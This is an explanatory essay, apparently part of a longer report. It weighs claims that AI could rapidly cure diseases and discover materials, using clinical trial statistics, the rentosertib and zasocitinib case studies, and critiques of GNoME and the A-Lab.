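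Ecosystems are harder still, because an intervention can reproduce and spread. In 1935 Australian officials released cane toads in Queensland to eat the beetles damaging sugar cane. The toads did little to the beetles, but they spread across the north of the country and poisoned native animals that tried to eat them. People recognized the mistake long ago but still have no way to remove the toads. An advanced AI might have predicted the failure, or it might invent a way to remove them. The AI would be wise to insist on a trial on a fenced island first, but the trial would have to last long enough for the animals to breed.

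## Designing drugs and ending disease

AI companies make their largest near-term promises about medicine. There is little reason in physics to doubt that most diseases can be cured or prevented. Vaccination wiped out smallpox, and doctors already cure some leukaemias. The dispute is over how quickly AI could bring new cures. That depends on how much of the delay is due to a shortage of good ideas, and how much is due to the time cells, animals and patients take to respond.

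### The compressed 21st century

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicted that powerful AI would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". Many biologists expected much less, because AI can analyse data but can't by itself produce more or better data. Amodei, who worked in biology before moving to AI, agrees that good data are scarce. His own bulk measurements of proteins were noisy and did not show which type of cell a protein came from or where in the cell it had been. But he argues that powerful AI would do a biologist's whole job, including inventing new ways to measure.

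His estimate starts from the history of the field. He thinks that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are tools for measuring living things or changing them precisely. His examples include better microscopes, cheap genome sequencing, the gene-editing method CRISPR, and CAR-T therapy, in which doctors reprogram a patient's immune cells to attack a cancer.

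Amodei then argues that talent limits how often such discoveries come. The same few people often make several of them. Many could also have come years earlier. Biologists had known about the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Successful projects often began as cheap sidelines that few people believed in, which suggests that money was not the main constraint. Since most of the discoveries do not depend on one another, many AI scientists could pursue them at once. Amodei guesses that discoveries would come at least ten times as often, and that the rest of medical progress would mostly follow from them.

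He is very sceptical that AI could fit a century of progress into a single year. Some discoveries need earlier ones as tools, animals take months to respond, and laboratories have to build new equipment. Too many things would have to work the first time. Yet he is open to the idea of a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years, because he thinks the delay is roughly constant, with a few rounds of experiments taking a few years however many projects run at once.

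The history is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody keeps a list of the cheap sidelines that few people believed in and that failed. Discoveries also take a long time to become treatments. Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and their colleagues showed in 2012 that CRISPR could cut DNA at a chosen place, and regulators approved the first medicine that uses it in late 2023. If AI produced ten discoveries like CRISPR in one year, each would still face a similar delay, so AI would have to shorten those eleven years too in order to compress the century.

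Amodei's forecasts for particular diseases were more qualified than his slogan. He thought cancer cases and deaths could both fall by 95 per cent or more, but that some rare and difficult cancers might persist. He noted that the cancer death rate has been falling by about 2 per cent a year, and inferred that human scientists were on track to eliminate most cancer this century anyway. A decline of 2 per cent a year would cut the death rate by 87 per cent in a hundred years, and would take nearly 150 years to cut it by 95 per cent. Part of the past decline also came from people giving up smoking, which laboratory research can't speed up.

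He expected Alzheimer's disease to become preventable, but warned that existing damage might be very difficult to reverse. He also expected treatment for heart disease to improve. He guessed that human scientists would cure or prevent most mental illness within a century, and that AI could shorten this to 5 to 10 years.

### "Relics of the past"

In November 2026 Anthropic began marketing its shares to investors before its stock-market listing. In the accompanying video, Amodei promised that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Can AI cure cancer?*).

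EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) points out that Amodei's earlier forecast depended on the arrival of powerful AI and set a different goal for each disease. The date has hardly moved. In October 2024 he thought powerful AI might arrive as early as 2026, and he wrote that on an aggressive schedule his predictions could come true in 7 to 12 years, or between 2031 and 2036. The newer forecast of less than a decade, counted from November 2026, also ends in 2036. But the passage for investors presents the aggressive schedule as the expected one and leaves out the exceptions. If doctors can prevent new cases of Alzheimer's in 2036 but can't repair damaged brains, millions of people will still have the disease.

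Anthropic's seven co-founders were more careful in their letter to investors. They wrote that AI could "bring cures for major diseases within reach" and would speed up biology and medicine, "potentially curing" cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and others. One of their present-day examples is much smaller. They say Anthropic's AI can cut the time it takes to write a clinical trial report from months to minutes.

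Amodei had also sounded different in August, when he wrote that the promise to cure cancer had become "more a cliche than it is inspiring" and that most people thought it deceptive, according to Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon*. He said the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered. Axios' *AI turns to health care for an image fix* (2026) reports that he hoped that same month for "some early glimmers in the coming months" from Anthropic's work in biology.

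Doctors and drug executives immediately objected to the November forecast. Karl Lauterbach, Germany's former health minister, called it impossible to cure cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years. *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back* (Marcus, 2026) collected many other replies. The cardiologist Eric Topol, who is very optimistic about what AI can do for health, also used the word "impossible". Dave Ricks, who runs the drug company Eli Lilly, thought the forecast unlikely and expects steady, incremental progress. He wrote that "the map of biology is still largely a blank page", and that proof from randomised trials in people takes longest. Angelo (2026) had already reported in March that Ricks doubted AI would cure cancer.

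Rich Law, another critic in Marcus's collection, wrote that data exist for less than 1 per cent of biology and that a drug needs five to eight years of trials in people. On that estimate, medicines meant to end these diseases by late 2036 would have to enter human trials by late 2028 if trials take eight years, or by late 2031 if they take five. Nicolas Kirchuk, a critic in the same collection who runs a company that develops cancer drugs, said that a drug entering trials now would reach patients in the 2030s. He thinks a more realistic goal is to turn advanced cancer into a chronic disease that people live with, as many now do with HIV.

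Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, gave the bluntest reply, calling such projections "complete BS". According to Shrivastav's *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?*, Leiden said that Vertex had evaluated about 50 AI firms on the analysis of 10,000 compounds, and that none had independently produced a viable drug. This is useful evidence about the tools those firms had, but weak evidence about AI that outperforms the best biologists. The estimates of trial length are a stronger objection, because a better molecule does not automatically shorten a trial. However, they assume that future trials will resemble today's, which Amodei disputes.

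Ending heart disease also depends on people using the drugs that laboratories develop. Cheap pills already lower high blood pressure, one of its main causes, yet the World Health Organization estimates that only about one in five adults with the condition has it under control. Amodei argues that people generally use medicines once they exist, unlike some other technologies. That is a fair description of a vaccine or a single course of treatment, but it fits less well when people without symptoms must see a doctor and take a pill every day for decades.

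### From target to approved drug

A drug project usually begins with a target, a protein whose activity seems to drive a disease. Chemists then look for a molecule that blocks the target or changes how it works. They adjust the molecule until it reaches the right tissue, lasts long enough in the body and doesn't affect other proteins. After tests in cells and animals, the company chooses a candidate and asks regulators for permission to try it in people.

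Trials in people normally have three phases. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives these figures from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA):

| Phase | People | Main question | Usual length | Share that moves on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Does it seem to work? | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
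| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | Does it beat the alternative, and is it safe in a larger group? | 1 to 4 years | About 25% to 30% |

The company then applies for approval, and the FDA reviews the evidence. The whole process can take up to 15 years and cost $2.6 billion, according to estimates cited in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026).

AI has mostly changed the steps before clinical trials. The drug company Insilico Medicine uses it to choose targets and design molecules. The company's paper *AI Meets IPF* reports an average of 13 months from project start to drug candidate, compared with an industry average of two and a half to four years. It adds that none of this matters if the drugs fail in trials.

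Reports of such speeds call for some caution. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* describes an early success in which an AI designed molecules that blocked the protein DDR1 in laboratory tests. Critics objected that the system had relied on substantial knowledge of what already bound to DDR1. The widely quoted timeline also left out the time spent developing the model. The molecules worked, but DDR1 was not a hard test of discovering drugs from scratch.

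### The record at the end of 2026

By October 2026 the FDA had not given full approval to any drug that AI discovered or designed. The best test of AI across the whole process is rentosertib, Insilico's pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that steadily scars the lungs. Existing drugs slow the disease but don't stop it. *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, from PUMCH, the Beijing hospital whose doctors led the rentosertib trial, reports that about five million people have the disease and that patients live an average of three to four years after diagnosis.

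Insilico first used AI to find a protein to target. *The Millennia-Long Development of Drugs Associated with the 80-Year-Old Artificial Intelligence Story* describes how the researchers trained the AI on genetic and chemical data from patients with scarred lungs, and on scientific papers and trial results. They then filtered its suggestions for proteins that a new, patentable small molecule could probably block. They chose TNIK from the shortlist. According to one of the trial's lead investigators, nobody had linked it to fibrosis before.

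A second AI system proposed molecules to fit TNIK. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, these had to bond with a specific part of the protein, and the researchers added a water-repelling group to fill a deep pocket. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren et al., 2024) reports that the work took about 18 months from target to drug candidate. The researchers also tested the drug's safety in 78 healthy volunteers.

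*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2025) reports a Phase IIa trial that enrolled 71 patients at 21 sites in China. The researchers randomly assigned patients to take a placebo or the drug for 12 weeks, at 30 milligrams once a day, 30 milligrams twice a day, or 60 milligrams once a day. Patients could continue their usual medicines. The trial mainly tested safety, and the drug was generally well tolerated, though some patients had liver problems or diarrhoea.

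The researchers also measured how much air patients could breathe out after breathing in fully. This volume rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients taking 60 milligrams once a day and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres in those on placebo. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* puts the smallest change that matters to patients at about 80 millilitres, so an effect of this size would be valuable.

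But each group had only about 18 people. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* gives the placebo group's 95 per cent confidence interval as a loss of 116.1 millilitres to a gain of 75.6, or roughly 96 either side of the average. If results on the top dose varied as much, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about √2 times as wide, or 136 millilitres. That is more than the 119-millilitre difference, so chance could still explain it. Evidence on quality of life was largely inconclusive, although patients on the top dose reported less trouble with coughing. The researchers asked for longer trials in a larger and more varied group of patients.

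A Phase III trial is now under way. The first patient took the drug in September 2026, and Insilico plans to compare it with a placebo for a year in about 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres. The trial registry lists October 2029 as the expected date for the main results. One lead investigator expects the trial and the regulators' review to take three to four years in total if all goes well. By comparison, AI may have saved one and a half to three and a half years in finding the candidate, a stage that usually takes three to five years.

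Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is much closer to approval. In two Phase III trials, 69 to 71 per cent of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13 per cent on placebo. The drug company Takeda has applied for approval, and AIAIAI.FYI expects the FDA's decision in the first quarter of 2027.

It is debatable whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug. Nimbus Therapeutics identified it in 2020, after using physics-based simulation with machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds. The company's research president, Peter Tummino, does not want to call it the first approved AI drug. AI also did not have to find the drug's target, the protein TYK2, because another company's drug had already helped psoriasis patients by blocking it. Zasocitinib is therefore good evidence that computers can help design an excellent molecule, but it is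 no evidence either way on whether they can work out the cause of a disease.

Hassabis has spoken of an "end of disease" within the next decade, but Isomorphic Labs, the drug company he runs alongside Google DeepMind, has yet to test a molecule in people. Its software predicts how a possible drug fits a protein and how tightly it binds, and looks for pockets on the protein that chemists had missed. Isomorphic describes its laboratory results as positive. pharmaphorum's *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in massive third round* (2026) reports that the company raised $5 billion in November 2026, bringing its total to more than $7.7 billion.

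Verge Genomics used AI to find a drug for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, but the drug did not get past an early trial. Bilodeau reports that AI-discovered drugs have so far passed Phase 1 trials more often than traditional ones, but that this advantage may not last into later trials.

In 2024, the first systematic count, by Madura Jayatunga and colleagues, found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs had passed Phase 1, but only 4 of 10 had passed Phase 2. The Phase 2 result is close to the ordinary rate, though with only ten drugs the true rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent. Companies also decide for themselves which of their drugs to call AI-discovered and whether a trial has gone well enough to continue.

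### Where drugs fail

To see how much each phase matters, take the FDA's rough pass rates and use 27.5 per cent, the middle of its range, for Phase 3. The chance that a candidate passes all three is 0.70 × 0.33 × 0.275, or about 6 per cent. Changing one rate at a time gives:

| Case | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 | Passes all three | Candidates per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA's rough figures | 70% | 33% | 27.5% | 6.4% | 16 |
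| Better Phase 1 | 85% | 33% | 27.5% | 7.7% | 13 |
| Perfect Phase 1 | 100% | 33% | 27.5% | 9.1% | 11 |
| Twice the Phase 2 rate | 70% | 66% | 27.5% | 12.7% | 8 |

Raising the Phase 1 success rate from 70 to 85 per cent, about the rate for AI-discovered drugs so far, would prevent few failures overall. Even if every candidate passed Phase 1, more than nine in ten would fail later. Doubling the success rate in either Phase 2 or Phase 3 would halve the number of candidates a company needs for each success, but the Phase 1 rate is already too high to double.

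Other counts divide the failures differently. In one by the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American industry group, Phase 2 had the lowest pass rate. Between 2011 and 2020, about 52 per cent of drugs passed Phase 1, 29 per cent passed Phase 2 and 58 per cent passed Phase 3. About 8 per cent passed all three phases and regulatory review to reach the market.

Phase 1 mostly tests whether people can tolerate the molecule, and chemists can make it more tolerable by designing it better. Phase 2 begins to test whether acting on the target helps patients. Even a perfectly designed molecule will fail in Phase 2 if the target has little to do with the disease, and designing it in three months instead of three years only makes it fail sooner. Choosing the right target therefore matters more than designing molecules faster.

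Research on past drugs suggests that choosing better targets makes success more likely. In 2024 Eric Minikel and colleagues reported in *Nature* that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed when human genetic evidence linked the target to the disease. The drug company AstraZeneca began choosing projects more strictly after reviewing its failures, and made having the right target the first of its five tests. The share of its drug candidates that completed Phase 3 rose from 4 per cent in 2005–2010 to 19 per cent in 2012–2016. The tests also covered safety and the choice of patients, which may have contributed to the rise. Still, people achieved this by choosing projects better, without much help from AI.

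AI could therefore bring large gains if it can judge targets better than people do. In The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs*, Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan says that large drug companies together spend $150 billion to $200 billion a year on research, yet have produced only 800 to 1,000 drugs in 120 years. The evidence so far is too thin to show whether AI's judgement is better. Rentosertib's target came from AI and looks promising, but Verge's AI-found drug failed.

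Even with a 6 per cent success rate and no better targets, AI could yield many drugs by supplying thousands of candidates for trials, but testing them would require a large number of patients. At the FDA's rates, a hundred successes require nearly 1,600 candidates and about 360 Phase 3 trials. With 300 to 3,000 people in each, the Phase 3 trials alone would need between 110,000 and 1.1 million patients. Copying AI scientists would not add any patients, and people with a rare disease can join only so many trials.

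### Better drugs and smaller trials

Amodei accepts that clinical trials are slow, but blames much of the delay on drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so researchers need a huge trial to tell whether it does more good than harm. He expects powerful AI to find drugs with much larger effects, which would need smaller trials and get through approval faster. He thinks such a drug could go from start to finish in about a year.

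The statistics support the point about size. When researchers compare averages, the number of patients they need in each group is roughly

patients per group ≈ 16 × (*σ* / *d*)²

Here *σ* is the spread of results between patients and *d* is the effect of the drug. A trial of this size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect of size *d* at the usual standard of proof. Doubling the effect cuts the number of patients needed to a quarter.

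The same holds for a yes-or-no result, though the formula differs slightly. Suppose 12 per cent of patients recover on placebo and 70 per cent on the drug, as in the zasocitinib trials. About ten patients per group would be enough to detect the benefit. If the drug raised recovery to only 17 per cent, researchers would need nearly 800 per group.

The leukaemia drug imatinib shows what Amodei has in mind. Doctors gave it to the first patients in 1998, nearly all those on an adequate dose responded, and the FDA approved it in 2001. But imatinib worked so well because chemists knew which faulty protein drove the disease. Researchers had spotted the damaged chromosome behind that protein in 1960 and took decades to trace how it caused the cancer. Amodei's reply therefore also depends on knowing what to target. AI that can identify the causes of diseases will probably speed up trials as well,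 but without that knowledge, designing molecules faster will not produce many drugs as effective as imatinib.

A drug with a large benefit may still need a large trial, because researchers also have to look for rare harms. If a drug seriously injures one person in a thousand, researchers need to give it to about 3,000 people to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one case. Regulators often accept uncertainty about rare harms when a drug treats a deadly cancer, but they are right to accept less for a pill that healthy people would take for decades.

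Trials of preventive drugs also take time, however effective the drug is. Amodei cites the COVID-19 vaccines, which regulators authorised after about nine months but, he thinks, could have approved in about two. Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine prevented about 95 per cent of cases, yet its main trial needed roughly 43,000 people because only 170 of them had caught the disease by the final analysis. In a pandemic, infections accumulate within months, but a trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's in healthy 50-year-olds might have to run for twenty years before enough people in the placebo group fell ill.

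Researchers can sometimes avoid such a wait by measuring an early sign of disease. Amodei hopes for a reliable measure of how fast someone is ageing, partly because he thinks AI might double the human lifespan to about 150 years. But a drug can improve such a sign without helping the patient. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because people with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. A large trial then showed that patients given one of two such drugs died more than twice as often as those given a placebo. Before trusting a measure of ageing, researchers would have to show that changing it makes people live longer, and the first such study would take many years.

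Amodei's reply is therefore most convincing for diseases that respond visibly to treatment within weeks or months, such as psoriasis, many infections and some cancers. For these, going from idea to approved drug in a few years seems possible. His reply is much less convincing for preventing Alzheimer's and heart disease, two of the four diseases he told investors would be gone within a decade.

### Simulated cells and patients

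If computers could predict how a drug would act in a person, researchers could discard most failures before Phase 1. Amodei hopes that better animal and cell models, or even simulations, will reduce the number of rounds of human trials. In the bottleneck formula, this would raise *r*, the factor by which the wait shrinks.

Simulated patients have already replaced animals in one narrow case. In 2008 the FDA accepted a simulator from the University of Virginia and the University of Padua as a substitute for animal tests of the software that controls insulin pumps. It contained 300 virtual people with type 1 diabetes, whose blood sugar responded to meals and insulin. The simulator worked because doctors understood that response well. For Alzheimer's or depression, researchers don't know which quantities to simulate.

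Whole cells are much harder to model. In 2012 a team at Stanford University simulated the life cycle of *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with only 525 genes, by combining 28 smaller models of processes such as copying DNA. A human cell has about 20,000 genes that code for proteins, and biologists don't know what many of them do. Most of the newer projects, which their developers call virtual cells, train a neural network instead of modeling every process explicitly. The network learns from experiments in which researchers switch off a gene or add a drug and then record how gene activity changes.

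Early results were disappointing. In 2025 Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders tested several such networks on cells in which researchers had changed two genes at once. None predicted the outcome better than adding up the effects of changing each gene alone. The networks had thus failed to learn how genes influence one another, the main thing a virtual cell has to get right.

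More data should help, and laboratories can now produce it quickly. In 2025 the company Tahoe Therapeutics released measurements of 100 million cancer cells exposed to more than a thousand drugs. But cancer cells in a dish have no immune system, liver or bloodstream, and many drugs that work in a dish fail in people for that reason. AI firms are also trying to remove delays in laboratories. Anthropic formed partnerships with two American research institutes in February 2026, and Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026) mentions coordination problems that can stretch a research project into years.

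Virtual patients can already make some trials smaller. A model trained on past patients forecasts how each volunteer would have done on placebo, and researchers use the forecast to remove some of the random variation from the results. If the forecasts have a correlation *ρ* with what happens, the trial needs only 1 − *ρ*² times as many people. A correlation of 0.5 cuts enrollment by a quarter, though each remaining patient still has to be followed for as long. The model can learn to forecast placebo outcomes from thousands of past patients who took a placebo. No such data exist for a drug that nobody has taken yet, so a model must predict its effects from an understanding of the biology that researchers lack.

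More capable AI could improve these simulations a good deal by choosing more informative experiments and finding patterns in existing data. Regulators would still need evidence before they let a simulation replace a trial. Developers could provide it by publishing their predictions before the results of Phase 2 and Phase 3 trials are released, so that anyone could check how many were right. Rentosertib's trial would be a good place to start, but its results are unlikely before late 2029.

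## Finding new materials and automating the laboratory

Better batteries, solar panels and alloys should be easier for AI to develop than cures, because testing them doesn't involve waiting for patients to recover, and physicists have known the equations that govern atoms and electrons since the 1920s. Many materials better than those industry uses now are almost certainly possible, though nobody knows yet whether that includes some of the most wanted ones, such as a superconductor that works at room temperature and ordinary pressure. AI has made it far easier to find candidates, but so far it has done much less to turn them into something a factory can sell.

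### From electrons to properties

A solid's properties depend mostly on its electrons. In copper, some electrons drift freely between the atoms, so copper carries a current. In diamond, the outer electrons all form bonds between neighbouring atoms, which makes diamond hard, transparent and a very poor conductor. Electrons also largely determine which arrangements of atoms are stable, because atoms tend to settle where the total energy is lowest. Someone who could calculate that energy exactly could predict most of a material's properties before anyone made it.

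Erwin Schrödinger published the equation for doing so in 1926. Its solution, the wavefunction, has to cover every combination of positions the electrons could occupy, because each electron repels all the others. Each electron has three coordinates. If a computer samples ten points along each coordinate, one electron takes 10^3 numbers and *N* electrons take 10^(3*N*). The ten electrons of a water molecule would take 10^30 numbers. An iron atom, with 26 electrons, would take 10^78, within a few powers of ten of the number of atoms in the observable universe. The physicist Walter Kohn called this an "exponential wall" in his *Nobel Lecture* (1999). Chemists can approximate the wavefunction without storing all of it, but the accurate methods require too much computation beyond a few dozen atoms.

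Kohn won his Nobel Prize for density functional theory (DFT), which offers a way around the wall. In 1964 he and Pierre Hohenberg proved that the lowest energy of a group of electrons depends only on their density, meaning their average concentration at each point in space. The density has three coordinates however many electrons there are, so on the same coarse grid it takes 1,000 numbers for either water or iron. The computing time for a DFT calculation grows roughly as the cube of the number of electrons, so a calculation with twice as many electrons takes about eight times as long.

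The theory is exact, but nobody knows the formula for one of its terms, the exchange-correlation functional, which covers the ways electrons avoid one another. *Derivative Informed Learning of Exchange-Correlation Functionals* (2026) attributes almost all of DFT's error to this term. Users have to pick from hundreds of approximations, and some common ones predict that iron(II) oxide, an insulator, is a metal. *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains that predicting reactions reliably requires errors below about 1 kilocalorie per mole. Present approximations usually have larger errors, so a large fraction of the candidates that computer searches send to the laboratory fail there.

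Luise and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, trained a neural network called Skala to supply the missing term. They used about 400,000 energy differences, nearly all of which they had calculated with slow, accurate methods. Skala's average error on a standard set of molecular tests is 2.8 kilocalories per mole, lower than that of leading approximations that require more computation. This is impressive progress on a problem chemists have worked on for sixty years, and the accuracy keeps rising as the team adds data. But an error that large in a reaction's energy barrier would still change the reaction's predicted speed at room temperature about a hundredfold. The tests also leave out transition metals, which matter in magnets, catalysts and battery electrodes.

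### Learning from finished calculations

Even DFT is slow once a model contains more than about a thousand atoms. Researchers therefore train neural networks on millions of DFT calculations to estimate energies and forces directly from the positions of the atoms. The computation needed to run such a network grows only in proportion to the number of atoms.

*ILMlip* (Hänseroth and Dreßler, 2026) reports rapid improvement in these networks on a benchmark that has them sort about 250,000 hypothetical crystals into stable and unstable. The best score rose from 0.57 to 0.94 out of 1 in about three years. The score combines the share of a network's stable picks that are correct with the share of all stable crystals it finds. The correct answers come from DFT, so a perfect score would only mean perfect agreement with DFT.

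The networks that Hänseroth and Dreßler built give up some accuracy for speed. One of the smaller ones can simulate a nanosecond of motion in 10,000 copper atoms in less than 15 minutes on a single chip, about 900 times faster than a widely used alternative. Their clearest failure is with molten alkali chlorides, the family that includes table salt. The networks predict densities 11 to 18 per cent too low for these salts, partly because of errors in the DFT calculations used as training data.

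A nanosecond is also very short compared with the hours that chemists who make ceramics leave powders in a furnace. At the speed of that small network, simulating the same 10,000 atoms step by step through one hour of baking would take about 100 million years. Researchers have methods for skipping the long waits between rare events, but they need some idea of which events matter. Simulation is good at predicting how stiff a finished crystal will be, but much worse at predicting whether a given pair of powders will form that crystal within a few hours.

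### GNoME's 380,000 crystals

Google DeepMind's GNoME system searched for crystals nobody had made, starting from about 48,000 known stable ones. It generated candidates, for example by swapping elements in known structures, and a neural network estimated their energies and filtered out the unpromising ones. DFT calculations then checked the rest, and the results were added to the network's training data for the next round.

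Merchant and Cubuk (2023), in *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*, announced 2.2 million new crystals, of which 380,000 were stable. A crystal counts as stable if no mixture of other compounds containing the same atoms has a lower energy. All 2.2 million were stable when compared only with previously known materials, but only about 380,000 remained stable when they were also compared with one another.

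According to *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023), the full account in *Nature*, other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures. This is good evidence that GNoME can identify real crystals. But the 736 are only about 0.2 per cent of the stable list, and chemists probably make the easiest compounds first, so the predictions may be less reliable for the rest.

In 2024 the materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined GNoME's list and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, believable and useful. Many entries were small variations on known compounds, and thousands contained radioactive elements, such as promethium, that are too scarce to use. GNoME's stability predictions are also for perfect crystals at absolute zero. The list includes no recipes for making the compounds and gives no use for most of them.

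### The A-Lab and its critics

The A-Lab, a room of robots and furnaces at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, was designed to make predicted crystals. Berkeley Lab tested it using some of GNoME's calculations and the lab's own database. In November 2023, Nathan Szymanski, Gerbrand Ceder and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days of continuous work.

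For each target, software trained on published papers suggested which powders to mix and how hot to bake them. Robots mixed and baked the powders, then put the product in an X-ray machine. Atoms in a crystal scatter X-rays into a pattern of peaks, and another program compared these peaks with those expected from the target. If the target made up less than half of the product, the system could try a different recipe. It tested 355 recipes, and 37 per cent of them worked. For most of the 17 targets it failed to make, the reactions were too slow.

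Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, questioned the results within days. In a 2024 paper in *PRX Energy*, he, Josh Leeman, Leslie Schoop and colleagues reviewed every reported product and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. In some cases the program had matched the peaks badly. More often it had overlooked disorder. Many of the targets were crystals in which two metals alternate in a fixed pattern. If the metals instead share the same positions at random, the X-ray peaks can look almost the same, but the substance is often one chemists already know. The critics thought overlooked disorder explained about two thirds of the claimed successes.

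The heat of a furnace favours this kind of disorder because random mixing increases entropy, which matters more as the temperature rises. When two elements share positions equally, the advantage of disorder is *kT* ln 2 per shared position, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At 1,000 °C, this is about 76 thousandths of an electronvolt. If a quarter of the atoms sit in shared positions, the advantage averages about 19 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom, which is enough to overturn many predictions made for absolute zero.

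Ceder replied that a person could analyse the X-ray patterns more carefully, but that the aim had been to show what a laboratory could do on its own. That is a fair defence of the robots, which did make dozens of samples, but it doesn't support the claim of discovery. The critics reached their verdict through a better analysis of the published data, without new experiments, so a more capable AI could have spotted the problem before publication.

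### Robots, companies and products

Automated laboratories have done better at improving known kinds of material than at discovering new ones. In 2020 a mobile robot at the University of Liverpool ran 688 experiments in eight days and found a mixture six times as good at making hydrogen from water and light as those it started with. In 2025 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) described CRESt, a system in which AI models read papers, plan tests and direct robots. Over three months it explored more than 900 recipes and ran 3,500 electrochemical tests. It found a fuel-cell catalyst made of eight elements that gave 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium. Both projects had a number to improve and a quick way to measure it.

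In 2024, Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory reported screening 32 million candidates for a solid battery electrolyte, the part that carries charge between the electrodes. The computers cut the list to 18 in about 80 hours. Making and testing one of them took months. The material replaces up to 70 per cent of the lithium with sodium, and it worked in small prototype batteries.

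Investors expect much more. Periodic Labs, which Cubuk co-founded after working on GNoME, raised $300 million in September 2025 to build AI scientists with their own laboratories. That December, Google DeepMind said it would open an automated materials laboratory in Britain during 2026. Orbital Materials had arranged to test an AI-designed carbon-capture material at an Amazon data centre. But at the start of 2026, none of these firms had announced a product on general sale containing a crystal discovered by AI. Manufacturers do sell paints, plastics and alloys whose recipes they adjusted with machine learning, which is useful but far from making materials to order.

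In May 2025 MIT announced that it had "no confidence" in the data or the research behind a study that had seemed to show AI already speeding up industrial discovery. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, had reported that scientists at a large company found 44 per cent more materials with AI's help, and newspapers and economists quoted the study widely. An editor's note in Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025) records MIT's announcement.

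### Would a faster mind need fewer tests?

In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026), Nathan DeBardeleben of Los Alamos National Laboratory asks what would hold science back if machines did all its computer work better and more cheaply than people. He imagines a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions, simulations narrow them to 40, and the programme chooses six to make, but there is only enough instrument time to measure two. Better thinking would improve the choice of those two, but it couldn't supply a measurement that nobody has made. That point holds even though the example is imaginary and DeBardeleben's employer owns many scarce instruments.

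A formula by Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, shows how much better choices could help. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) he imagines a researcher who picks the best available idea with probability *q* and otherwise picks at random. If a share *p* of the ideas are good, then

chance that a test succeeds = *q* + (1 − *q*) × *p*

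If one idea in ten is good, a researcher with *q* = 0.1 succeeds in 19 per cent of tests, while a perfect chooser succeeds every time, or 5.3 times as often. The advantage grows as good ideas become rarer, but between these two it can never exceed a factor of ten. In Luuk's simulations, even the perfect chooser needed 902 units of time to finish when each test took 100 units, compared with 9.4 when each took one.

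The ceiling of ten depends on how often human researchers pick well. If they did so only once in a thousand times, the ceiling would be a thousand. A bigger problem is that Luuk's tests take the same time whoever designs them, so intelligence can only change which test comes next.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect intelligence to change the tests themselves. They think machine minds could run at least 10,000 times faster than ours, but accept that they would sometimes have to wait for results. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another part of their online supplement, describes several ways to shorten the wait. A better reasoner might find the answer in old data, or think of a quicker test that is just as reliable. It could run many rough tests at once, or use one experiment to investigate several questions and separate the results afterwards. It could also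 build faster equipment, or design a product that works whichever theory turns out to be right. In the bottleneck formula from the first section, all of these raise *r*, the factor by which waiting shrinks.

Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Human Genome Project as one example. It finished two years ahead of its fifteen-year plan after its researchers improved their methods and equipment. That is a modest saving, and the later fall in the cost of sequencing supports their argument better. Reading a human genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and now costs less than $1,000.

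They also point to Einstein, who worked out general relativity from very little data. The theory explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit, so physicists had good reason to believe it before the eclipse measurements of 1919. Materials research probably offers less scope for that kind of insight, because physicists already know the basic law. Researchers usually lack a fact about a particular substance, such as which impurity makes it crack.

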